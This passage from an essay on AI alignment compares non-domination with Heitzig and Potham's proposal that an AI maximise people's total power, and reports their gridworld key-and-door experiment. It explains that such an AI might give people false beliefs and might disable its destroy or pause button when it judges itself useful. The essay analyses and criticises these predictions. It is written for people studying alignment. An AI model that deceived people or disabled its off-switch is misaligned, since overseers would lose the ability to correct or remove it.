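Heitzig and Potham chose this rule partly to protect a person's last binary choice. Suppose Ann and Ben each have two certain options, so each contributes ½ to a total of 1. If the AI takes away one of Ann's options, her contribution alone rises to 1, so the total is worse than before however many options Ben gains.

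The protection is weaker when several other people gain. Suppose Cara also has two options, which makes the total 1.5. If Ann drops to one option while Ben and Cara each go up to eight, the total is 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25. This lower total counts as an improvement, so at that moment the AI has a reason to take away Ann's last choice. A side constraint would protect Ann more firmly.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one robot and one person. The person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door, but the robot didn't know this. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that an AI can learn to help without knowing what someone wants, at least in a very simple world. The grid had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would balance different people's power.

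Heitzig and Potham also worked out what such an AI would tend to do in simple situations. It would make binding promises about how it will respond to instructions, usually divide resources fairly equally, and ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. But it might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to a worse result. It would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also disable its pause button if it considered itself useful enough. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it increases people's total power. They call for independent researchers to look for dangers in the whole approach.

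A republican would object to the missing pause button in particular. The measure counts what people can achieve given how the AI will probably behave, so a kindly master who granted every request could score very well. Heitzig and Potham partly address this by having the AI assume that people expect the worst behaviour it hasn't ruled out, which gives it a reason to make promises. They also suggest having it assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or reducing people's power. It would then have a reason to help people manage without it. But this treats the danger as a matter of probability, as Carter and Kramer do, and a sufficiently helpful AI might still decide the risk was worth taking.

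### How much the alternatives demand

Neither alternative requires an AI to learn human values in full, but both demand more than non-interference.

| | Non-interference | Non-domination | Maximising human power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an AI comply by doing nothing? | Usually | Only if others can control it | No |
| May it sacrifice one person's protection for others' gain? | No | No, each person needs adequate and equal protection | Yes, in some cases |
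| What must people agree on? | Where the boundaries are | The basic liberties, and who controls the AI | Which goals count, and how to weigh people's power |

Maximising human power is more than a minimal standard, because it gives the AI a positive duty towards everyone it can affect, with no obvious point at which it has done enough. An AI that left a person as it found her would fail if it could have given her more options. The AI might also have a reason to cross one person's boundary to give several others more options.

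Pettit's full ideal isn't minimal either. He thinks a society probably needs a good deal of redistribution before everyone can pass the eyeball test, and most of that redistribution has little to do with how an AI behaves. But designers and governments could require only that the people subject to an AI keep an effective way to check, correct and remove it. This is close to a minimal standard, because people who disagree about what the AI should do can still agree that those subject to it should be able to correct or remove it.

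Training alone cannot meet even this narrower requirement. Somebody has to build the controls, decide who may use them, and keep them working as the AI improves. People must also be able to manage without the AI, or they have little real power to remove it.
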